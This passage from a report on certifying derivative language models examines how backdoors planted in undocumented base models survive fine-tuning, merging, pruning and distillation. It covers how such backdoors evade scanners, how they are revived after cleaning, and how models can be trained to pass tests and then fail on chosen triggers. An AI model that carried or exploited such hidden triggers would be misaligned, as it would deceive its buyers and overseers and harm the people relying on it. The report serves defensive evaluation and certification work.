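| Weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts and replies only | 1 | 0 |

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the pattern is discouraging for a buyer who can only send prompts to a model. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity, and trying to provoke revealing behavior. Someone certifying a model built on an undocumented base will usually have the weights but not the data, and none of the four teams worked under those conditions.

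## Removing hidden behaviour that cannot be found

A certifier who can't find a hidden behaviour can still ask somebody to clean the model, in the hope of removing any that exists. This is like overhauling a used aircraft part so that its history matters less. But a workshop can measure an overhauled part against approved tolerances, and no such measurement exists for a behaviour that nobody has found.

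There are four main ways to clean a model:

| Method | What the developer needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trusted examples | Potentially every weight, usually by a little |
| Pruning or resetting | A way to choose weights, often with some trusted examples | The chosen weights become zero or take new values |
| Merging | Other models with the same design | Each weight becomes an average |
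| Distillation | Prompts, and a new model to train | New weights replace the old ones |

### Further training on trusted data

Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor without removing it, as in *Sleeper Agents* and the experiments by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) cites a similar failure with LoRA adapters.

SEAM, a more drastic method described by Reese and colleagues, makes the model forget on purpose. The developer first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, which damages both its normal skill and the backdoor, and then restores the normal skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples. This suits a classifier with one narrow task, but a small dataset probably couldn't restore everything a general-purpose language model would need to relearn.

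Further training can also weaken the model's refusals, even if the data are harmless.

### Pruning, resetting and projecting weights

A developer who has reconstructed a trigger can prune the neurons that respond to it. Other methods work without a reconstructed trigger. For example, ETF-FT, from TrojAI, overwrites a network's last layer with fixed new weights and retrains the rest on a little clean data.

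Pruning can damage a model's ordinary abilities. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, triggers still worked 24% of the time after a simple form of pruning. Accuracy on ordinary images after pruning was 71% for the backdoored models and only 51% for the clean ones. A certifier who required this pruning for every model as a precaution would ruin many clean models.

Fu and Gao tested a more selective edit, called projection, on LoRA adapters. The developer adds a phrase to some ordinary prompts, finds the direction u in which the adapter's output changes most, and removes that direction from the adapter's matrix B:

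new B = B − u(uᵀB)

If u is (1, 0) and a column of B is (3, 4), the column becomes (0, 4). In Fu and Gao's main test, this cut the trigger's success rate from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. The method also worked when the added phrase was a polite ending such as "thank you" instead of the trigger, because the adapter has only a few directions and amplifies the strongest one in response to almost any added text. It should fail if a backdoor is spread evenly across the directions, which is how Fu and Gao explain its weaker results on one of their models.

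Projection relies on a clean base model. A developer who removed every direction in the adapter would get back the base model, along with any backdoor it contains.

### Merging with other models

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the weights of a suspect model equally with those of other models, on the theory that each backdoor would then be in only a minority of the models.

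In tests on BERT models that classify film reviews, averaging the weights of one backdoored model and one clean model cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 59%. Averaging one clean model with five models that had different backdoors cut it to 13%, close to the 9% for a clean model, which sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. Accuracy stayed at about 93%. Averaging worked less well in some tests where the backdoored model had trained for longer than the clean one. In the worst combination, the trigger still worked 67% of the time.

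Attackers can also prepare a backdoor for merging, as in *All-in-One*, where greater dilution made the attack stronger. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging eventually defeated another attack of this kind:

| Number of models averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger success | 92% | 88% | 17% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

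The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test may have used as few as 24 prompts.

Averaging has a more basic problem if the backdoor is in a shared base. Suppose again that C stands for the clean weights and B for the backdoor, and that two honest developers add changes F₁ and F₂. The average of their models is:

½(C + B + F₁) + ½(C + B + F₂) = C + B + ½(F₁ + F₂)

If both models contain the backdoor, averaging them dilutes their legitimate changes but leaves the backdoor at full strength. A useful second model would have to share C but not B. Such a model may not exist, because models trained separately from random weights don't line up well enough to average. Arora and colleagues' method works only on models with the same architecture and the same kind of task.

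### Distillation into new weights

In distillation, the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so a backdoor that never fires while the teacher is answering is unlikely to pass to the student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), backdoored Llama 2 teachers complied with harmful requests about 20% of the time with the trigger present. For students trained on clean prompts, the rate stayed below 6%.

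The outcome can be very different if the prompts contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse any request containing the string "tq". They then trained smaller students on the teachers' answers and next-token probabilities for 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

| Model family | Trigger position | Teacher refuses | Student refuses |
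|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 96% | 16% |
| Qwen | End | 99.5% | 95% |
| Llama | Random | 99.5% | 47% |
| Llama | End | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma | Random | 99.9% | 79% |
| Gemma | End | 99.7% | 97% |

The students scored 37% to 46% on MMLU, compared with 55% to 64% for the teachers, though some of this gap is probably due to the students' smaller size. Llama and Gemma students also learned the end-of-prompt trigger from 150 refusals that the researchers had written, with no teacher involved. Poisoned training data can therefore give a student a backdoor even if its teacher has none.

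A careful developer would use prompts from a trusted source and train only on the teacher's written answers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained this way inherited little of a refusal backdoor, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities could inherit much more. These precautions don't eliminate the risk. Sumit and colleagues cite an attack that builds triggers from common tokens, so the backdoor can pass to a student that never sees the whole trigger.

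The student's starting weights matter too. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained one copy to imitate a model that had never been trained on Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they trained both on Korean text, the copy learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept something useful for learning Korean. A student that started from random weights and learned to give the same outputs picked up Korean about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on it. Starting from random weights also removes the shared starting point that most subliminal learning seems to need.

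Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old model, but the repair then requires more compute. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues were removing known abilities, which they first suppressed in the teacher. A developer can't do this with an unknown backdoor and has to hope that none of the prompts activates it.

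### The Anti-BAD challenge

The Anti-BAD challenge, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, compared cleaning methods under conditions fairly close to a buyer's. According to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, teams had no training data, no information about the backdoors and no clean copies of the models. They worked on text generation, classification and multilingual classification. The *Starter Kit* supplied three backdoored models for each task, and the *Competition Rules* limited the final evaluation to 24 hours on one data-centre GPU.

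The score combines utility (performance on clean inputs) with mitigation (resistance to the backdoor):

score = √(utility × mitigation)

A method with 83% utility and complete mitigation scores about 91, and so does one with complete utility and 83% mitigation. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) published these final scores, along with those of a weight-averaging baseline and of reference models trained on clean data:

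| Task | Winner (AIST_ICT) | Clean reference | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

Six of the nine teams beat weight averaging overall, but weight averaging outscored the winner on both generation tasks. The winner's lead came mostly from classification. The winner also scored higher overall than the clean reference. This doesn't mean its models were cleaner, because the score also measures ordinary accuracy and a clean model can give the attacker's answer by mistake.

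These results probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Few buyers have three backdoored models for the same job, and some of the teams' test inputs contained triggers. Teams also submitted answers rather than repaired models, so the scores don't show whether a later owner could revive a backdoor.

### TrojAI's repair rounds

TrojAI added repair to its competition in its second phase. It measured success by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the backdoor removed by the share of ability kept:

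fidelity = (trigger success before − trigger success after) ÷ trigger success before × (ability after ÷ ability before)

If a repair cuts trigger success from 80% to 20% and the model's test score from 60 to 54, the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. For clean models, the first part counts as 1. The language-model round used MMLU to measure ability, and its leaderboard included these entries:

| Entry | Trigger success after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
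|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second highest | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Example entry | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest trigger success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The best score is less impressive than it looks, because leaving every model untouched would have scored about 0.43. The leaderboard averages imply that about four in seven of the models had backdoors, so the clean models alone would have produced that score. The entry that suppressed triggers most also reduced the models' MMLU accuracy to the level of guessing among four options.

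A method for image classifiers did much better, with a fidelity of up to 0.97. It used a second network to correct the classifier's internal activity as it ran. The developers had trained the second network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, so its training included many similar attacks. The method also left the backdoor in the original weights, so anyone who copied the classifier without the second network would get the backdoor too.

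Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the model is completely clean.

### When the known trigger stops working

All these scores depend on the tester knowing the trigger. If the trigger stops working after cleaning, the backdoor may be gone, or it may now respond to something slightly different. Sumit and colleagues found that their Gemma teachers responded to "tq" anywhere in a request. But when a teacher had been trained with "tq" at the end, its students responded only when it was at the end. A tester who tried these students with "tq" in the middle would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

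*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) argues that the original backdoor survives in defended models, and describes how an attacker can alter the trigger so that it works again. The attacker doesn't need the defender's cleaned model, because they can clean their own copy and search for a new trigger there. Kaneko argues that filters have a related weakness, because an attacker whose backdoor responds to a general rule can make a new trigger for each one the defender blocks.

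*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) therefore recommends measuring how well a cleaned model resists attempts to bring the backdoor back. Fu and Gao did this by training adapters on five poisoned examples:

| Starting point | Trigger success after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter cleaned by most existing methods | 92% to 100% | 100% |
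| Clean base with a new adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter cleaned by Fu and Gao's improved method | 0% | 25% |

The first column shows that most methods left traces of the backdoor, even though the trigger no longer worked. The improved method removes several directions and replaces them with directions from a harmless adapter. In a larger test, its figure after two passes was 43%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar relapses in models that process images and text, where 50 poisoned examples were enough to revive backdoors after pruning.

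This test is better at showing how thoroughly a model was cleaned than how dangerous it is. Someone who can train the model on poisoned examples can give a clean model a backdoor in two passes, so they have little need for the remains of an old one. The test also requires examples of the right trigger, which a certifier doesn't have when the backdoor is unknown.

### Mitigation without detection

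Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes neutralise even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong for a few inputs. To calculate 12 + 7 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 63, and asks for:

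12 + 63 = 75

7 − 63 = 44 (−56 plus 100)

75 + 44 = 19 (119 without its first digit)

The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. An error planted in 12 + 7 has little effect because the user almost never asks that question directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function, such as a price that rises steadily with floor area. The defender picks two random inputs on a straight line through the input of interest, runs the model on both and extrapolates. If the model outputs 14 at distance 4 and 16 at distance 6, the estimate at distance 0 is 10. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median, because an attacker who corrupts only a few inputs can't control most of the random ones.

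The method guarantees that the final answer will be almost the same whichever accurate model the supplier provides, backdoored or not. The defender can check average accuracy with random labelled examples, without trusting the supplier. But the method magnifies small errors. In the example above, an error of 0.1 in the second answer changes the estimate by 0.2. With 100 input values, the basic method guarantees an answer to within 1 unit only if the model is usually accurate to within 0.0005.

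The proofs also cover low-degree polynomials and certain yes-or-no functions built from a limited number of strong patterns, including shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength from trusted data. This produces a new model, whereas the linear and polynomial methods correct one answer at a time.

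None of this yet works for language models, because it relies on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure. Nobody has a formula for working out the right response to "write a secure login page" from the responses to other, random prompts. Rewording the prompt and comparing the answers isn't enough, because an attacker can corrupt the answers to a whole group of similar prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the search for broader, more realistic classes of problem to future work.

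### Cleaning or starting again

Averaging needs no training and projection takes seconds, but these two methods leave the most doubt about whether the hidden behaviour is gone. Distillation into fresh weights is more thorough, but it can take a large share of the compute needed to train a new model. Every method produces a new set of weights, so somebody has to test the model's abilities and refusals again.

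The alternative is to repeat the fine-tuning on a base model with better training records. For a small LoRA fine-tune, this often takes little compute if the developer still has the data. It would be much harder for Composer 2, because Cursor's own training used most of the compute. A buyer usually can't repeat the fine-tuning without the publisher's dataset, but could use trusted prompts to distil the model into a documented base if the licence allows it.

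A documented base model may be less capable, and its records can't rule out 250 poisoned documents in the training data. But if the data are public, a certifier can search them, and if the publisher saved checkpoints, the certifier can replay parts of the training. Cleaning an undocumented model makes neither check possible. A developer who can afford to repeat the fine-tuning on a documented base should therefore usually do so, and reserve cleaning for models that would be too expensive to replace.

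## A grading scheme for derivative models, worked through

A buyer who can't replace an undocumented base model still has to decide what its derivative can safely be used for. The PROGRESS protocol deals with a similar problem for reclaimed steel by grading the evidence about each beam and limiting the beam's use accordingly. The illustrative scheme below applies the same approach to model weights. No standards body has adopted it.

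### The grades and the permitted uses

- Grade A: the model and all its ancestors have attested training records, which the certifier has checked using evidence the publisher doesn't control.
- Grade B: the records have a gap, but the certifier has run a full set of tests on the exact file.
- Grade C: the records have a gap, and nobody independent has tested the file.

A single undocumented ancestor rules out Grade A, because the derivative could have inherited anything from it. Very few current models would qualify. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a developer publishes the weights, data and training code, users can't confirm that the data and code produced those weights. Training twice on the same data usually gives different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training. Verifiable training has worked on models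 with about a billion weights, while hardware attestation has worked only on small models and fine-tuning.

This is harsh on fully open models such as OLMo and Pythia, which would get the same grade as a well-tested model with no training records. A certifier can search the open models' training data and replay parts of their training, so a real standard would probably need a grade between A and B.

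Tests are optional for steel that still has its documents. Pimentel and colleagues intend them to confirm that the steel is the one described in those documents, rather than to establish its strength. For model weights, comparing hashes confirms the match in seconds. But a Grade A model would still need tests of its behaviour, because its training data could be poisoned even if its records are accurate.

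Engineers can assume that untested steel is the weakest common grade. The nearest equivalent for Grade C, though not a good one, is to assume that the model will do the worst thing its permissions allow, so it should have very few permissions.

The consequence class depends on the use, so the same weights can be in class 1 for one buyer and class 3 for another.

| | Class 1: little harm, easily undone | Class 2: serious harm possible, but a person or a simple rule can stop it | Class 3: serious harm before anyone can step in |
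|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Suggesting titles for a staff newsletter | Summarising letters that staff check | Acting as an agent with access to credentials |
| Grade A | Permitted | Permitted | Only if somebody trustworthy has examined the data, and with limits outside the model |
| Grade B | Permitted | Permitted, if the model has no network access or credentials | Not permitted |
| Grade C | Permitted, if the model also has no confidential data | Not permitted | Not permitted |

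The steel protocol is more lenient because it allows undocumented steel in the most critical buildings after extra tests. An engineer learns more about the steel's strength from those tests, but a certifier who ran extra tests on a model would learn almost nothing about whether it has a secret trigger.

### A merged model for summarising letters

Suppose a city council wants to summarise letters from its tenants. A supplier offers TenantBrief, an equal merge of two fine-tunes of the same 8-billion-weight base model. One fine-tune writes plain-English summaries and the other has learned housing terms. Two known companies made the fine-tunes and kept the training data. But an anonymous account uploaded the base model, and its model card describes the training data only as "web text". The council, the models and the figures below are invented.

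The council would run a compressed copy on its own server, without internet access. Staff would use the summaries to sort the queue, then read each letter before acting on it. The certifier collects this evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the merge from the two fine-tunes and the base | Identical to the supplier's uncompressed file |
| Test the ancestry of the fine-tunes and the base | Both fine-tunes match the base; the base matches none of 60 well-known models |
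| Summarise 3,000 past letters | 12 summaries (0.4%) left out a deadline or a sum of money |
| Summarise 600 pairs of letters that differ only in the tenant's name | No clear difference |
| Send 500 dangerous requests | Refused 94%; the plain-English fine-tune refused 97% |
| Scan the base, both fine-tunes and the merge for fixed trigger phrases | Nothing found |
| Repeat the tests and scan on the compressed copy, on the council's server | Similar results |

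The first check is possible because merging is only arithmetic, so anyone with the same files, recipe and software can repeat it. This makes the evidence for the merge good enough for Grade A. The base has no such evidence, which limits TenantBrief to Grade B.

Because the base matches no well-known model, the certifier has no clean version to compare it with and must rely on scanners that don't need one. Researchers have at least tested these scanners on models of this size.

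The certifier also can't infer the merged model's safety from its parents. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of models that had been altered to become unsafe when combined. The merged models complied with up to 85.4% of harmful requests, although the separate models were much safer.

The 12 bad summaries imply an error rate of between 0.2% and 0.7%, with 95% confidence. A tenant could lose their home over a missed deadline, so the use is too serious for consequence class 1. It belongs in class 2 because staff read the letters. If they get busy and start relying on the summaries, the use moves towards class 3 even if nobody changes the model. The council could check for this by occasionally planting a wrong summary and seeing whether staff notice.

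Somebody could still send a letter containing a trigger. At worst, a member of staff would see a false summary beside the letter they are about to read.

### The wording of the certificate

The steel protocol requires the seller to separate tested properties from assumed ones, and a certificate for weights should do the same:

> This certificate covers one file, the 4-bit version of TenantBrief with the hash printed below, running on the council's present server. It does not cover modified copies. In a test on 3,000 past letters, 0.4% of summaries left out a deadline or a sum of money. A scanner for fixed trigger phrases found none in this file, the uncompressed merge, its two parents or the base. The certifier does not know who trained the base, what data they used, or whether anybody planted hidden behaviour in it, and the scans do not settle this. The grade is B and the consequence class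 is 2. The council may use this model to summarise letters for staff who read each letter before acting on it. The model must have no network access, no credentials and no means of sending messages. This certificate expires on 30 June 2027. It lapses earlier if anyone changes the file, its settings, the server or the model's permissions, or if the certifier learns of a serious fault in an ancestor.

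A seller would probably want to remove the paragraph on what is unknown. Without it, a reader could easily take Grade B to mean that the certifier had ruled out a backdoor.

### The same model as an agent

The council then proposes to let TenantBrief act on the letters. TenantBrief would log in to the housing system with a caseworker's password, update records and reply to tenants by email.

The weights and the evidence haven't changed, so the grade is still B. But the use is now in consequence class 3, and the certifier should refuse. An attacker who knows a trigger could put it in as many letters as they like. The trigger may also be something no test would include. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a warning that gives a customer's name and a future date as examples.

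Summarising another 30,000 old letters would not change the decision, because the council needs to be sure that no letter can make the agent misuse the password, and nobody knows how to verify that for this model. The US nuclear rule against accepting items whose critical characteristics cannot be verified seems right here too.

### How far the comparison with steel holds

In some ways weights are easier to certify than steel. A laboratory has to break a piece of one beam and infer the strength of the others, but a certifier can test the exact file the buyer will use, as often as necessary, without damaging it. Weights don't deteriorate, and every copy with the same hash contains the same numbers. One set of tests could serve thousands of buyers, provided the buyers avoid the hardware differences that CertiK exploited.

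The comparison is weaker when the seller is hostile, because a publisher can train a model to pass tests and then fail on inputs the publisher chooses. A steel dealer can lie about where a beam came from, but can't make it pass a strength test and then fail on command.

Steel is also predictable in a way that models are not. A beam that is 5% weaker than expected carries roughly 5% less, so an engineer can allow for the uncertainty with a 15% margin. A model can handle a million letters correctly and then do something completely different when the next one contains three extra words, and no safety factor covers that kind of change.

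Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can change its behaviour anywhere, whereas cutting a beam to length leaves the rest of it as strong as before. Each modified model is therefore a new item that needs its own tests. A family like IBM's Granite 3.1, with its 146 known descendants, could need 146 certificates. Certifiers could perhaps shorten the tests for a routine compression, but the *All-in-One* attack targets that step.

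The steel protocol's paperwork therefore suits model weights better than its statistics do. A certifier can follow the protocol in listing tested and unknown properties separately and in limiting use, but has no basis for treating full tests as a replacement for lost records.

### Isolation instead of proof

One reply is that nobody needs proof about the model if it can't do much damage. Medical-device makers reason this way when they assume that software of unknown provenance will fail and put safeguards around it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes something similar for language models. A company would admit a model only after checking claims about its identity, file format, scan results and required permissions. The system would enforce the permissions as a contract, and a model without enough evidence would go into quarantine.

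The council could redesign its agent along these lines so that TenantBrief has no access to the password and can only propose one of three actions: booking a repair, changing a phone number or passing the letter to a caseworker. A short conventional program would hold the password and reject any other request. It would also check that the letter's sender matches the tenant's record, allow at most 50 changes a day and notify the tenant of each one. This would put the use in consequence class 2, where Grade B is enough.

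The new limits may do more for safety than any amount of scanning. Suppose an attacker who controlled the original agent could cause £2 million of damage, and the limits reduce this to £2,000. The greatest possible loss is then a thousand times smaller, however common backdoors are. In the earlier scanning example, a clean result made a backdoor only ten times less likely.

But, as with medical software, isolation helps much less when the model makes the main judgement, such as whether a tenant is about to become homeless. Code is an even harder case because, although a coding model can run in a sealed sandbox, the code it writes later runs elsewhere with different permissions, and any subtle flaw in that code is carried outside the sandbox.

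The safeguards may have faults, and staff tend to loosen limits that slow them down. Isolation is still the best option for narrow jobs, and it makes Grade B useful. But isolation is a poor option for a buyer who wants an agent with broad powers, because the restrictions remove most of what the buyer is paying for.

### Existing grades and checklists

Existing openness grades measure something different. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into three classes by how many of 17 components, such as data, code and documentation, the producer has released under open licences. Producers report their own results, and the framework relies on the community to dispute false ones. It expressly leaves out security, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and provenance. A high class therefore means that a certifier has plenty of material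 to examine, whether or not anyone has examined it.

OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) favours measuring each component of a model separately. This would suit a certifier, who may need the training data but have little use for the licence on the documentation.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) includes a score for provenance itself:

| Score | Model provenance |
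|---|---|
| 0 | Untracked |
| 1 | Stated |
| 2 | Documented |
| 3 | Cryptographically signed |

This is a sensible way to rank record-keeping, but the top score is too easy to earn, because a publisher can sign a model without naming its base. The scale would be more useful to a certifier if the top score required someone other than the publisher to check the history.

Buyers' checklists can have the opposite fault. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* lists three questions for staff to answer before approving a model: can they trace its origin and training data, has it passed structured tests that reflect the real use, and does it have a named owner, a recorded version and a review date? If the answer to the first question is no, the instruction is not to proceed.

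TenantBrief would fail that question even if it were only used to summarise letters. Most popular open-weight models would also fail if staff applied the question strictly, because their developers disclose little about the training data. A rule this strict encourages people to answer generously. The checklist's practical advice is better. It includes running a new model in a sandbox without real credentials, giving it only the access it needs and keeping its logs where it can't change them.

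### Certification bodies and assurance cases

In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated red team or a certification body test models before any critical use. They also recommend checking provenance, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring the model as it runs, because no single safeguard is enough. The recommendation is sound, but these testers would start with weak tools. Reese and colleagues list AI agents and models with more than 7 billion weights among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all.

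Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, have a more detailed proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough estimates of cost:

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
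| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the two lower levels were achievable in the near term, and audits at those levels are unlikely to detect fraud. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon.

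All four levels require a company that auditors can interview and whose files they can inspect, and TenantBrief's base has no such company behind it. The prices would also be far too high for one council buying one small model, although 2,000 buyers of the same file could split a $300,000 audit for $150 each.

*ServeGuard* (2026) observes that a buyer who relies on a confidential audit must trust the auditor instead of the publisher. Brundage and colleagues would address this with a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

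They also recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. For the council's letters, the argument might be:

1. The summaries rarely leave out anything important. The evidence is the test on 3,000 letters.
2. Staff catch the remaining errors. The evidence is the trial with planted mistakes.
3. The model can't act by itself. The evidence is an inspection of the server's settings.

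This is more informative than a letter grade because it shows which evidence matters. The conclusion depends heavily on staff reading the letters and not at all on the backdoor scan. A similar argument for the unrestricted agent would have to claim, without adequate evidence, that the model contains no harmful hidden behaviour. A certifier could use the grade as a short label and attach the full argument for anyone who has to rely on it.

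### Expiry

Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings should include their assumptions and lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. TenantBrief's certificate does this by listing the changes that would invalidate it.

It also needs a fixed expiry date because, even if the weights stay the same, researchers may discover new attacks, better scanners may appear, or someone may learn more about the base. A period of about six months is arbitrary, but renewal needn't cost much if nothing has changed, because the certifier can run newer scanners on the same file. The council should also pin the exact version, as the University of Oxford advises, since a system that automatically loads the latest version could suddenly replace a certified model.

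### Recall

Suppose somebody finds a backdoor in TenantBrief's base. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that stopping downloads slows a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. A recall might then go as follows:

1. The repository stops downloads of the base and publishes its hash.
2. Certifiers search their registers and suspend every certificate that lists the base as an ancestor.
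3. Certifiers contact the certificate holders, and other owners search their own inventories.
4. Owners with poorly documented models run ancestry tests against the base.
5. Owners stop using affected models or tighten their permissions until they have a replacement.

The register would be one of the most useful products of certification, because the publisher of a base model has no list of who uses it, and the register would partly serve as one. It would omit uncertified models.

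Ancestry tests could find some of those. Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone. They also warn that the watermarks developers add to identify a model's outputs can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantization. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a search of the roughly 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face would produce about 2,900 false alarms, and it would miss companies' private copies, which outsiders can't search.

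Software companies usually end a recall with a patch, but Zingg and colleagues point out that language models have no simple and robust equivalent, so the council would need to replace the model. In the meantime, staff could easily go back to sorting letters without summaries. That would be harder if an agent had been doing the sorting for two years, because there might be nobody left who knew how to do it.

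Publishing the trigger would let owners test their models, but it would also let any attacker exploit the affected ones. Certifiers and large users should probably get it first, under a short deadline. A model that doesn't respond to the trigger may still be unsafe, given what Sumit and colleagues found in their distilled student models.

### Liability

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a commercial supplier will be liable for damage from a defect without the victim having to prove fault. Faulty updates and missing security updates can count as defects while the manufacturer still controls the software. The rules are a directive, so each country has to pass its own law, and by 4 December Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

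ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. This leaves a large gap for agents with credentials, because a stolen password is more likely to empty an account than to injure anybody. The council's contract would have to cover such losses. Some suppliers will resist, and ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

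The EU considered separate liability rules for AI but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain. In October, Members of the European Parliament were split over reviving the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

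TenantBrief's supplier could be liable for a fault in a base it didn't make, with nobody to pass the claim on to, because the account that uploaded the base is anonymous. The account's owner could come forward, but Zingg and colleagues note that a backdoor is hard to attribute to a developer, because someone else may have poisoned the data before the developer collected it. Liability would therefore tend to fall on the nearest identifiable seller, which gives that seller a good reason to pay more for a documented base.

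Certifiers have a similar reason to avoid promising that a model is "free from backdoors", which no current test can justify.
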